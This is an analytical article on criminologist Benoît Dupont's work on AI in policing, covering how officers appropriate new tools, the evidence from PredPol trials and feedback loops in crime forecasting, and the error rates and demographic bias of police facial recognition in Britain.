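# Benoît Dupont on AI and algorithmic tools in policing

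## Dupont's approach: how police organisations change the tools they adopt

Benoît Dupont is a professor of criminology at the Université de Montréal who studies how new technologies change public and private security. Police forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate where crime will occur, match faces in video against databases, and search seized phones and computers. Dupont starts with the organisation that buys the tool, whereas discussion of these tools tends to start with what the software can do. He asks who uses the tool, for what, and how far that use departs from what the seller and the police chief intended.

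His interest in the subject predates the current generation of AI. In December 1999 he gave a paper in Canberra, *Policing in the information age*, about past technological errors. According to *Benoît Dupont*, his author page at the publisher Dunod, he held the Canada Research Chair in security and technology from 2006 to 2016 and then a chair in cybersecurity. By February 2024, the date of his online *Bio*, he held the Canada Research Chair in Cyber-Resilience, and his research had moved largely to online fraud, cybercrime groups and the needs of victims. He has kept some interest in algorithms, and in 2022 co-wrote *Cognitive assemblages*, an article on the moderation of online content. The Council of Canadian Academies (2021), on whose 2014 policing panel he sat, describes part of his work as the study of how security technologies are "developed, marketed, used, and sometimes evaded".

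### The 2018 report

Dupont's main work on police AI is *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Crime and Criminal Justice*, which he wrote with Yuan Stevens, Hannes Westermann and Michael Joyce for the Korean Institute of Criminology. It is dated December 2018 and was the second joint project of the institute and the Université de Montréal. Dupont alone signed the preface. He and his co-authors call the work exploratory. They draw on examples from around the world and follow the course of a crime from the offender to the police, the courts and the prison service. They use "law enforcement" to mean domestic police, excluding intelligence agencies and immigration officers.

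Dupont and co-authors mostly mean machine learning when they write about AI. In older, rule-based programs, a programmer wrote the rules by hand. They give the example of a program that tells cats from dogs by checking for whiskers, and so fails when a cat has lost them. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies many examples, usually with the right answer attached, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". The program represents each example as a set of numbers, called features, and predicts an answer. It then measures the error and adjusts itself slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds, it can label pictures it has never processed before. Deep learning, a branch that passes the data through many layers of calculation, also finds the relevant features without a human choosing them, but people often cannot explain a particular result. The program learns whatever patterns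 the examples contain, including any past discrimination they record. The report predates the chatbots that made large language models familiar, and its short account of machine-generated content covers faces, music, speech and video.

Dupont and co-authors divide police uses of this technology into crime detection and prediction. Detection means finding out whether someone has committed, or is committing, a crime. This category includes software that classifies objects in images, recognises particular faces or number plates, transcribes speech, locates gunshots, analyses DNA and sifts digital evidence. Prediction uses past data to estimate where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Predictions are harder to check than detections. An investigator can check a detection against something that happened, but a patrol sent to the site of a predicted burglary may deter the burglar, in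 which case no one can tell whether the prediction was right.

Dupont and his co-authors make a modest claim about detection. They borrow from the forensic scientist Julie Mennell a list of the technology already present at a crime scene: intruder alarms, closed-circuit cameras, the victim's phone, the investigator's laser scanner and the fingerprint reader. They conclude that AI "merely" gives such equipment new capacity to process and analyse information. Yet they open the same chapter by warning that AI could make unprecedented surveillance and social control possible. The two statements are compatible only without the word "merely". Living under a thousand cameras is very different when software watches them all night than when nobody has time to watch them, even though the hardware is the same.

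In his preface, Dupont suggests that much of the public interest in the subject comes from science fiction in which machines foresee crimes and the state takes away people's freedom in advance. He thinks such outcomes are unlikely. He expects disappointments and failures, some of them unfair and hard to foresee, and a future "more reminiscent of Franz Kafka than of George Orwell". The surveillance in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* works, whereas in Kafka's *The Trial* an authority that nobody can explain arrests a man and never tells him the charge. Harm like that in Kafka's novel can occur even when the technology is poor, because it requires only an institution that acts on an output it cannot give reasons for.

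Writers have continued to compare police AI to science fiction. Dupont and co-authors opened their chapter on the police with *Minority Report*, the 2002 film in which police arrest people for murders they have yet to commit. They observed that everything in their summary of the film's world had come true by 2018, except the year and the habitual arrest of people before the crime. In October 2026, Blanvillain used the same film in *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA*, presenting a French police trial of AI for preventing riots as a step towards *Minority Report*.

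Dupont had already argued against both the hopeful and the fearful views of police technology in *La technicisation du travail policier* (2004). Manufacturers and their police clients held that technology was neutral and efficient, or at worst that its benefits justified its problems. Critics following Orwell and Michel Foucault saw it as an infallible instrument of a surveillance society. In Dupont's view, both camps attributed to the technology a rationality that no serious evaluation had established. He drew on the French theorist Jacques Ellul and the American sociologist Gary T. Marx to list the fallacies that sustain these beliefs, and most of his examples are mundane. Forces bought cars and radios to answer calls faster and then measured success by response time, although the public cared more about how officers treated them on arrival, provided the wait was reasonable. By the figures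 he cites, accidents with police vehicles in Queensland killed 13 people between 1992 and 1997, while police firearms killed 3. In one Australian force, a single query to the stolen goods file could take over an hour. He did not deny the danger to civil liberties, but he complained that it monopolised attention and hid the internal weaknesses that limit what police technology can do.

The final chapter of the 2018 report turns this outlook into four challenges:

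- Ethics: whether automated decisions respect fairness and equality before the law.
- Effectiveness: whether machine learning suits a field where data are limited and conditions keep shifting.
- Procurement: how a public body chooses and buys a product whose maker would prefer to keep the algorithm secret.
- Appropriation: what staff do with the tool once they have it.

Dupont remarks in the preface that ethics takes up most of the conversation. He and his co-authors think each of the four problems makes the others worse.

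### Appropriation

In the closing pages of the report, Dupont and his co-authors argue that police officers, crime analysts, judges and parole officers keep considerable freedom in what they do with a tool. They call the use of this freedom "appropriation". They accept that security technologies become compulsory and shape their users' daily practice. But they describe as a "sociological fiction" the assumption, which they make for most of the report, that AI systems arrive in a neutral setting where staff passively use them as managers and designers intended.

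Police staff can adopt a tool in a routine way, absorbing it into their existing habits and values, so that the reform managers hoped for never happens. They can also adopt it inventively, using it for an operational purpose that nobody had planned. In other cases, they may openly resist the tool or sabotage it.

The argument draws heavily on the sociologist Peter Manning, whose book *The Technology of Policing* (2008) is about crime mapping. Dupont and co-authors quote his rule of thumb that officers will use and modify whatever increases their sense of being effective, while what does not help them will be "destroyed, sabotaged, avoided, or used poorly". Dupont and Manning also edited *Policing Across Organisational Boundaries* (2019) with Chad Whelan. Another influence is *Policing the Risk Society* (1997) by Richard Ericson and Kevin Haggerty. Dupont wrote in 2004 that Ericson and Haggerty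 showed how the decisions, expenses, methods and regulations that accumulate around a technology reduce its effect and give staff opportunities to resist.

Dupont also wrote in the 2004 article that police managers buy technology partly to control their employees, and that officers look for weak points in a system to win back the autonomy it takes from them. He noted that police unions understand this and sometimes fiercely oppose new equipment. Convenience also plays a part. Users of offender-profiling software, for example, could easily reprogram it to fit their own subjective criteria.

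Dupont and co-authors therefore conclude that AI may be much less disruptive than people anticipate. Their last recommendation is for ethnographic studies, like those by Manning and by Ericson and Haggerty, in which researchers observe staff at work over a long period. They argue that only such studies would allow anyone to get past the "fetishism of algorithms" and see what officers and machines do together on an ordinary day.

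A related doubt concerns the information that goes into such systems. In *Knowledge Workers or "Knowledge" Workers?*, Brodeur and Dupont (2006) examined the fashionable idea that police had become specialists in knowledge. They looked at unreliable information and overload in criminal investigation, the handling of informants, political policing and counterterrorism, and judged it premature to speak of a paradigm shift. Jean-Paul Brodeur, Dupont's colleague at Montréal, died in 2010. Introducing Brodeur's last article, *Confiance, expertise et police* (2011), Dupont described the theory with some irony, saying that officers would distil a mountain of data into intelligence that would serve as an elixir of police effectiveness. The promise of machine learning is much the same, except that software does the distilling. If the data come from poor reports, a tool that officers adopt with enthusiasm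 may do more harm than one they ignore.

### What studies of police work show

Anthony Amicelle, another Montréal criminologist, gives the fuller account of how appropriation happens. It appears in a chapter he wrote alone for *Rapport de recherche sur l'avenir du travail policier*, a report by Dupont, Amicelle and colleagues for the city's police union. He borrows a distinction from the political scientists Pierre Lascoumes and Jean-Pierre Le Bourhis between avoiding an instrument altogether, diverting it to one's own ends, and going through the motions of using it when avoidance is impossible. The last practice should worry anyone who evaluates police software, because officers who only pretend to use a system leave logs that look like real use.

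The best example in Amicelle's chapter is of officers adopting a tool rather than sabotaging one. Samuel Tanner and Michaël Meyer (2015) studied patrol officers and their personal mobile phones. No force had bought or approved the phones as police equipment, but the constraints of the job led officers to use them as such every day. In Manning's research on crime analysis and mapping, which Dupont cites, forces acquired sophisticated tools with official backing. Knowledge of where crime happens improved, but the forces' history and organisation kept operations much the same. The limited effect of these tools fits Manning's rule rather well, as does the spread of the phones, which helped officers on the street and which nobody had ordered them to use.

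Officers can also have good reasons for ignoring a tool. Managers may record this as resistance to change, but it may be the system's only quality control. Amicelle quotes the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses and the criminologist Janet Chan on officers who trust forecasts less because they entered the underlying data themselves and know it is wrong or incomplete.

Brodeur's evidence suggests that announced reforms of police methods may change little of what officers do. In *Confiance, expertise et police* he reports that most officers carried on as before while their forces advertised a new approach. Planners at one point thought one officer in 500 was enough to staff a team for problem-oriented policing, a method that looks for the causes behind repeated incidents, though they later revised the figure. Detectives did not change how they dealt with citizens. Brodeur thought it almost impossible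 to establish how far any force had put a new model into practice. Claims about police use of AI are hard to verify for the same reason, since a force may hold a licence for a program while few of its officers act on the output.

Phones, maps and management reforms are simpler than machine learning, so these findings support the 2018 argument by analogy. They show that officers rework what they receive, but not how often, or that officers will be able to do so with every kind of system.

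### Tools that change the work anyway

Dupont's 2004 article supplies much of the evidence that technology can change police work even when officers resist it, which is a serious objection to the idea that AI will disappoint because officers will bend it to their habits. Officers on foot had known the people of a small district, but after the move to patrol cars they knew their territory as streets, junctions and dark corners. The radio let them call for help at once, and a graduated use of force replaced talking their way out of trouble. The telephone changed police work the most. Once households could dial an emergency number, call centres rather than supervisors decided what patrols did all day. Dupont borrows a phrase from the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, who called this a virtual coup d'état by the telephone. Officers could grumble about the dispatcher or take the long way round,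 but their work was still organised around the calls.

Dupont himself concluded in 2004 that police technologies indirectly help redefine the job. The 2018 report keeps this point in a subordinate clause and emphasises users' freedom. That emphasis is better justified for tools that need an officer's cooperation at the moment of use, such as a map that suggests where to drive, than for tools that determine which calls, names or images reach the officer.

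It is weaker still where the tool monitors its user. Amicelle, relying on the sociologist Bilel Benbouzid, describes how the makers of PredPol, a crime-prediction program, added satellite tracking of patrol cars so that managers could see how long each crew spent in the areas the software had selected. An officer who thinks the prediction is worthless can still go through the motions by parking there. This is appropriation of a sort, which Lascoumes and Le Bourhis describe, but the software still determines where the car is.

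## Predicting crime: what the software does and whether it works

PredPol forecasts where crime is likely to occur, while other programs rank individuals by their estimated chance of committing a crime or suffering one. Police can use place forecasts to decide where to patrol, but forecasts about individuals can lead officers to visit someone's home. In the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), Jillian Snider traces the popularity of the term "predictive policing" to the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, worked with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre (2022), in *Rapport du Canada sur l'intelligence artificielle et l'administration de la justice*, object that the term supports the sales pitch that crime can be foretold. In their view, the software uses statistics to suggest where or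 when a crime might happen or who might be involved, but doesn't explain why.

### Places: PredPol

PredPol grew out of a research project between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. Dupont and co-authors list three assumptions behind its forecasts. Repeat victimisation means that another crime is likely soon in a place where one has just happened. Near-repeat victimisation means that the risk is also higher in the places around it. For example, a burglar who got in easily has reason to try the same house again, or the one next door. Local search means that offenders tend to look for targets near places they already know, so crimes cluster.

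The mathematics comes from seismology. Aftershocks are most likely soon after an earthquake and close to it, and each can set off more. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the version that they tested with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. They divided each district into boxes 150 metres square, about the size of a city block, and calculated a crime rate for each box *n* at time *t*:

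λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the background rate of the box, estimated from a year of records. The sum runs over the past crimes in the box, and tᵢ is the time of each one. A new crime immediately adds θω to the rate, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω. Summed over all later time, the increase equals θ, the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off. If θ were 0.2, five burglaries would directly set off one more on average. Each morning the program recalculated everything and mapped the 20 boxes with the highest rates for each shift. It used only the type, time and address of reported crimes, and nothing about individuals. In this version a burglary does not raise the rate in the box across the street, so near repeats count only within the same box.

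### People: the Chicago list

Chicago's police used an algorithm to compile the Strategic Subject List, which estimated who was most likely to be involved in a future shooting, as perpetrator or victim. Drawing on the mathematician Hannah Fry, Dupont and co-authors report that the list was meant to help likely victims of gun crime, but officers came to use it as a "hit list" for pursuing offenders. This was a clear case of appropriation, and it required no change to the software because the list already covered both groups.

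Scoring people for risk was already an old practice. Dupont and co-authors cite a count of more than 200 tools used in courts and psychiatry to assess the risk of violence, and note that there was still very little good evidence of their accuracy in 2017.

A Canadian project could develop the same way as the Chicago list. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre describe a laboratory that the Saskatoon police, the University of Saskatchewan and the provincial government set up in 2015. Its model identifies children and young people at risk of abduction. The laboratory also plans to use the technology on repeat offenders and on people with addictions or mental illness.

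Chicago has since dropped its scheme, according to the Canadian news site rdnewsNOW. Other agencies still make predictions about individuals. In September 2026, Techdirt reported under the heading *predictive policing* on an investigation by the news site 404 Media into US Border Patrol units. These units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass names to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of a specific crime.

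### Forecasts against hotspot maps

Dupont and co-authors advise police to find out how accurate such a tool is before spending money on it. Their most basic reason for caution is that the forecasts may be little better than a hotspot map, which marks where past crimes were densest. They base this on Bilel Benbouzid's report that the designer of the original earthquake algorithm had tried it on Chicago crime data and seriously doubted that it transferred to crime.

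Mohler and colleagues report more favourable results. They ran "silent" tests, scoring forecasts that no patrol had acted on, so deterrence could not distort the scores. The algorithm and a police analyst each chose 20 boxes per shift, and the researchers later calculated how well maps of crime from the previous three or seven days would have performed. The table gives the share of targeted crimes that fell inside the chosen boxes.

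| District | Algorithm | Analyst | 7-day map | 3-day map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

The boxes covered only 0.11% of Maidstone's land at any one time, so 9.8% is far better than chance, but even there about nine in ten crimes happened outside the boxes.

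A map of the last few days of crime is a weak comparison for an algorithm that uses a whole year of data. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's boxes reappeared the next day, and 62% were still there after thirty days. A forecast that changes so little looks much like a map of chronic trouble spots, so it would be fairer to compare it with a map of the previous year's crimes. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which statistical models beat hotspot maps, including maps of chronic hotspots, but they did not run that comparison in this trial. Dupont's doubt therefore still applies in part, because the algorithm beat busy analysts and short-term maps but was not tested against a good long-term map.

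The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also found it difficult to distinguish predictive policing from hotspot policing. *Was the pope to blame?*, an analysis of another police trial, quotes their finding. Snider sees the similarity as a reason to favour prediction, since hotspot policing has some of the strongest evidence in criminology. But it is a poor reason to buy a software licence if a police force can map hotspots itself.

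### Patrols or software?

Crime fell in certain areas of Kent, Los Angeles and Alhambra, California, after police there tried PredPol. Dupont and co-authors, following Fry, point out that sending officers to those areas could have caused the drop, with or without an algorithm. The published Kent trial cannot show whether the algorithm made a difference, because the researchers never gave the forecasts to patrols there.

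The Los Angeles trial was well designed to answer this objection. The analyst and the algorithm each produced a map on 510 test days in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time. Patrols therefore went out whichever map was used, and only the choice of boxes differed.

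Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by 7.4%. They got this figure by comparing days with more and less patrol time, not by comparing the algorithm's days with the analysts' days. They estimated that on the algorithm's days there was one crime fewer for every 1,000 minutes that officers spent in the boxes, or 4.3 fewer a week in a division that would otherwise have had about 58. The estimate for the analysts' days was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. But nobody assigned patrol minutes at random. On a day with many crimes, officers answer more calls and have less time for the boxes, so days with less patrol time would have more crime even if the patrols deterred no one.

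The direct comparison is much less impressive. In the Foothill division, the published counts are 346 targeted crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood they work out at 8.7 crimes a day against 8.9. (The Southwest counts leave out some of the analyst's shifts, so the same sum would mislead.)

PredPol's founders later conceded the point. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, a 2018 article by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, says the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm had cut crime more than the analysts had. Yet its introduction credits algorithmic methods with preventing twice as much crime. The summaries that police chiefs are likely to read omit the caution. CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's guide to evidence, describes the difference between the two kinds of patrol as statistically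 significant. The research centre CEBCP, in *Micro Places*, rates the trial "Very Rigorous" and "Effective". The first rating is fair given the randomisation, but the second is stronger than the comparison with analysts can support.

The trial's seven authors also had an interest in the outcome, because two had founded PredPol, three sat on its board of advisers and the other two worked for the police forces involved.

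### Feedback loops

Dupont and co-authors warn that crime forecasts can be self-confirming because police detect more crime where they are present. They take this point about detection from the crime scientist Toby Davies, via Fry.

Suppose districts A and B each have 100 offences in a month. Residents report 31 in A and 30 in B, a gap that could be chance. The software ranks A higher, so the patrol goes there and finds 14 offences that nobody had reported. The records now show 45 offences in A and 30 in B, although crime is equal. The next forecast again ranks A higher, now by a wide margin, and further patrols there will widen the gap.

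The loop arises only if patrols find offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded and those offences feed the next forecast. Drug offences fit both conditions well, because much of what the police know about them comes from their own arrests. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the loop in 2016 with drug arrests in Oakland, California, using the kind of algorithm tested in Los Angeles. In Brantingham and colleagues' summary, each arrest raised the estimated rate in its box, which drew more police, who could then make more arrests.

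Brantingham and colleagues reply that most place-based systems, including the one in the Los Angeles trial, rely on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and car theft. In the example, software that used only residents' reports would still compare 31 with 30, however much the patrol found in A. It might send the patrol to A again, but the patrol's findings would not increase the margin.

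This removes only part of the problem. Brantingham and colleagues accept that a feedback loop may still direct police towards places where residents call them. Some residents are also less willing to call than others. If people in B distrusted the police and reported only 20 of their 100 offences, the forecast would favour A even if patrols added nothing to the data.

Deterrence can work against the loop, because if a patrol scares off burglars in A, reports there fall and A drops down the ranking. In Southwest, the share of crimes inside the algorithm's boxes was 4.7% when officers did not have its map and 3.9% when they did. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for police intervention, and suggest adding patrol times and locations to it.

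Brantingham and colleagues also looked for bias in the arrests made during the Los Angeles trial. The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. The researchers attributed this to the greater number of crimes there, since arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in Foothill (8.5% against 14.9%).

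The comparison can show only that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts. If the analysts' maps already led to biased arrests, equal shares would mean that the algorithm's maps led to equally biased ones. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased in the first place. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They add that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or personal information, as person-based systems commonly do.

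Dupont and co-authors also object that companies keep their algorithms secret. If even an expert like Fry cannot tell how PredPol works, a person accused of a crime may be unable to challenge it. The objection is overstated for the Los Angeles algorithm, since Mohler and colleagues had published the equation and the method for estimating it. A police force would still need the source code to know whether the product it bought ran that equation.

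### What police did next

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company, which had changed its name to Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, but place-based prediction continued.

Vancouver's police built their own system, GeoDASH, with academics and the company Latitude Geographics. According to *To Surveil and Predict* (2020), a study from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, GeoDASH predicts the six areas of the city where a break-in is most likely in a given two-hour period. Three are small and three are larger, apparently squares with sides of 100 and 500 metres. Police then patrol these areas to deter burglars.

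The Vancouver police adopted GeoDASH in 2017 after a six-month pilot. They said the pilot had contributed to a "substantial decrease" in residential break-ins, according to Blue Line's *Vancouver Police adopt GeoDash to predict property crime* (2017). Fry's objection applies here because the pilot also changed where officers went. Without a comparison like the one in Los Angeles, nobody can separate the software's effect from that of the patrols.

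The Tyee (2020) reported Citizen Lab's finding that Vancouver had been early to adopt both the technology and safeguards against over-policing. Citizen Lab still called for a moratorium on algorithms that process large stores of historic police data, until a judicial inquiry had set conditions for their use. In March 2022 the law professor Kristen Thomasen noted in UBC News' *All-knowing robots are not inevitable* (2022) that Vancouver was still choosing patrol areas by algorithm without a comprehensive policy, although Toronto's police board had just approved one. Montréal's police would not confirm whether they used such tools. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre report that when the question came up at a public meeting in 2019, the force dismissed it as a technicality of police investigations.

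According to Perrin (2026), Canadian police forces were still "using, or exploring" place-based prediction in March 2026. Perrin found no Canadian legislation specific to police AI. Butt (2026), in *Illusion of AI neutrality*, notes that the government does not formally and openly audit these tools, so the public depends largely on the police for evidence that the tools work.

### Marcus's ten limits

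Dupont and co-authors also had wider doubts about effectiveness, for which they drew on Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist who had founded a machine-learning company. Marcus argued that deep learning had so far succeeded only where data were plentiful and well labelled, as in image recognition and games. He listed ten limits of deep learning, and Dupont and co-authors applied each to police, courts or prisons.

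Several of the ten limits do not apply to PredPol because the algorithm used in the trials is not deep learning. An analyst can tell from one line of mathematics why a box ranks high. Dupont and co-authors nevertheless used PredPol to illustrate one limit, the failure to build in existing knowledge. They thought it revealing that its makers had borrowed from seismology when criminology had several theories of crime and place. This criticism is only partly right, because repeat victimisation is itself a finding of criminology, and Mohler and colleagues' model adds a long-term background rate to the short-term risk that criminologists were already mapping.

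Since 2018, AI has overcome some of the other limits that Dupont and co-authors described. They wrote that skill at translation would not carry over to a different task, that software struggled with the open-ended inferences an investigator makes effortlessly, and that humans would remain much better at combining knowledge from several fields. A single language model can now translate a witness statement, compare it with the rest of the file and point out a contradiction unprompted. It can often learn a new task from a handful of examples. Dupont and co-authors also feared that software would give all variables equal weight, so that a legal or moral consideration could not override the rest. A user can now state such a priority in plain words and the model will usually follow it, though a court should expect greater reliability.

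Progress on opacity, fragility and the confusion of correlation with cause has been less complete. A model can generate an explanation for its answer, but the explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. To illustrate fragility, Dupont and his co-authors cited an image classifier that mistook a horse for a frog after researchers changed a single pixel. Today's systems are less fragile, but they still make odd mistakes that a person would not. Police forces also still have to connect new software to computer systems that may be decades old.

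Better software does not remove the remaining limits, which arise because serious offences are rare, especially in a small area over a few hours. In Foothill, the algorithm's boxes contained 22 crimes in 62 days and the analyst's contained 11. The trial discussed in *Was the pope to blame?* "worked practically, but not statistically". Crime fell visibly across whole districts, but the tiny target areas had too few crimes to rule out chance. A more capable model could learn from other cities' records, but a force would still struggle to tell whether the forecasts worked on its own streets.

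Offenders, whom Dupont and co-authors call "a very innovative bunch", also adapt. A burglar who notices patrols on one block can try another. PredPol's algorithm took in new crimes every day, but its map changed slowly because it relied on a year of records.

Dupont and his co-authors discuss biased records separately from the ten limits, warning that software can give past discrimination a "scientific varnish". Arrest records reflect where officers went as well as who broke the law, so a more powerful model trained on them may simply learn the officers' habits more accurately.

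## Facial recognition and the automated analysis of evidence

Facial recognition picks out a person, whereas PredPol sends officers to a place and leaves them to decide whom to stop. An officer can check a facial recognition result by finding out who the person is. In 2018 Dupont and his co-authors judged the technology "error-prone" on the street, where cameras record faces at low resolution and from many angles.

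### How the software matches a face

Dupont and co-authors describe facial recognition in four steps. The software measures the face, for example the distance between the eyes or from forehead to chin. It encodes the measurements as a faceprint, compares that with a database of known faces, and reports a match. Newer programs use a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers, rather than relying on measurements that a person has chosen. The network is trained on labelled photographs to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people.

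Facial recognition software reports a match when the similarity score for two faces reaches a set threshold between 0 and 1, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Some British forces use 0.6 for live cameras. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people police are looking for.

A phone or passport gate only has to verify that a face matches the expected person, which takes one comparison. Police usually want to find out who someone is, so the software has to search a whole database. If it wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, the error would hardly matter at a passport gate. But a search of 180,000 photographs would return at least one wrong person about one time in six, and a search of 19 million would return 19 on average.

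Dupont and co-authors illustrate the problem with Google's FaceNet, which scored 99.6% on photographs of celebrities but 75% in the University of Washington's MegaFace challenge in 2015. They attribute the fall to the larger number of faces, but that is only part of the explanation, because the two tests set different tasks. The celebrity test was one of verification, in which the program judged whether two photographs showed the same person. MegaFace required the program to search for a person among up to a million other faces, and the results they cite came from photographs of people at different ages. A buyer choosing software for searches should therefore ignore verification scores.

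Dupont and co-authors also contrast faces with DNA, following Hannah Fry. Forensic scientists compare genetic markers that vary widely between people, and each extra marker lowers the chance that two strangers will match, whereas each extra face in a database raises the chance of finding a lookalike. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a larger DNA database also allows more coincidences. DNA's real advantage is that scientists know how common each variant is, so they can estimate the probability of a coincidental match. Facial similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance of a match. Dupont and co-authors add that twins can fool facial recognition, but an ordinary DNA test can't distinguish identical twins either.

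Police can use even a reliable method on people who never expected it. In 2018 Californian investigators identified a suspect in a series of rapes and murders after apparently uploading crime-scene DNA to the genealogy site GEDmatch and finding a relative. Dupont and co-authors urged police to consider the privacy of everyone else in such a database. The same question later arose in Britain over images of faces. POST reports that police forces had searched the passport database, which holds pictures of more than 45 million people.

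### Two ways to count mistakes

South Wales Police tried live facial recognition at the Champions League final in June 2017. The system generated 2,470 alerts, and 92% of them were wrong. In the London police's trials at a street carnival in 2016 and 2017, 98% of alerts were wrong. Dupont and co-authors treat these results as evidence of "extremely high levels of false positives".

Both percentages are shares of the alerts, and the share of passers-by whom the software wrongly flags can still be tiny. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are wanted. The software finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 100 people. Police therefore receive about 109 alerts, of which about 100 are false. The seller can truthfully say that the system correctly ignores 99.9% of innocent people, even though about 92% of the alerts are false.

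The rate in this example is also the limit for British police. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the national requirement is fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. A system could narrowly meet that requirement and still perform as badly as the one in Cardiff.

Current systems do much better. POST reports that London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in 2024–25 and received 2,077 alerts, 10 of which were false. The table compares the example with London's results. The middle row combines London's rate of false alerts with the example's small number of wanted people.

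| Per 100,000 faces | People correctly flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| London's false-alert rate, few wanted people | 9 | 0.3 | 3% |
| London, 2024–25 | about 70 | 0.3 | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the software, which wrongly flags far fewer people. The rest comes from more passers-by being on the force's watchlist, the set of faces it is looking for. The 2018 conclusion about false alerts is therefore out of date for live cameras, at least at the settings London uses.

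A correct alert means only that the person was on the watchlist. London's 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests. The list also includes people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop to check whether they are obeying a court order.

Police also can't tell from their records how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. To find out, University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during an Essex deployment. The software correctly identified only about half of those on the watchlist, although wrong matches were "extremely rare", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. The rate used in the worked example, nine out of ten, is much higher than the rate in this test.

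A deployment can also produce few false alerts and still not be worthwhile. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match, and no arrests resulted directly from the technology.

How much a false alert harms someone depends on what officers do next. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) states that officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for under five minutes, and arrested none of them. A camera also wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson in February 2024. According to the South West Londoner, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. He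 and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the force in court and lost. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says the court found that the force's policy complied with human rights law.

### Who gets flagged

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten people London's cameras wrongly flagged were black. The force called the imbalance statistically insignificant because the sample was small. Whether that is right depends on what share of passers-by were black. If half were, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about 5% of the time, but if a quarter were, this would happen only about once in 2,400 times. The watchlist could also contribute to the imbalance, since a group with more faces on it has more potential lookalikes.

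The Cambridge study in Essex found that the software correctly recognised men more often than women, and black participants more often than those from other ethnic groups, Computer Weekly reported, so a wanted person was more likely to be caught if he was black. Essex Police paused its deployments. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, then tested the same system and found no statistically significant difference at thresholds of 55 and above on the product's own scale, and the force settled on 55.

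The worst results come from searches made after a crime, which use different software. Police compare a suspect's picture, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 such searches a month.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software on 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The testers mixed the volunteers' pictures into a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs. When a volunteer was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

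The program sometimes wrongly named someone when the volunteer was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for black volunteers. The figure was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men. A threshold of 0.9 eliminated the false matches, but the program then found the right person in only 91.9% of searches for volunteers who were in the database.

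Such a mistake harms someone in the database who looks like the person in the suspect's picture, not the person pictured, and that someone is in the database because police once detained them. The test probably also overstates the software's accuracy, since most of the pictures were good and the database was about a hundredth of the size of the real one. Dupont and his co-authors' warning about large databases therefore still applies to these searches. The Home Office has bought replacement software, which it says can run without significant differences between groups.

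Police influenced how often these mistakes occurred. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep using a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. This fits Peter Manning's rule that officers favour whatever makes them feel effective, in this case a system that produced more suspects, even if some were the wrong people.

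The official safeguard is human judgment. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each examine a possible match and are supposed to look for other evidence before acting. But the software picks the closest resemblance from millions of faces, so even a wrong match is likely to look right. Only other evidence, such as an alibi or a phone record, provides an independent check.

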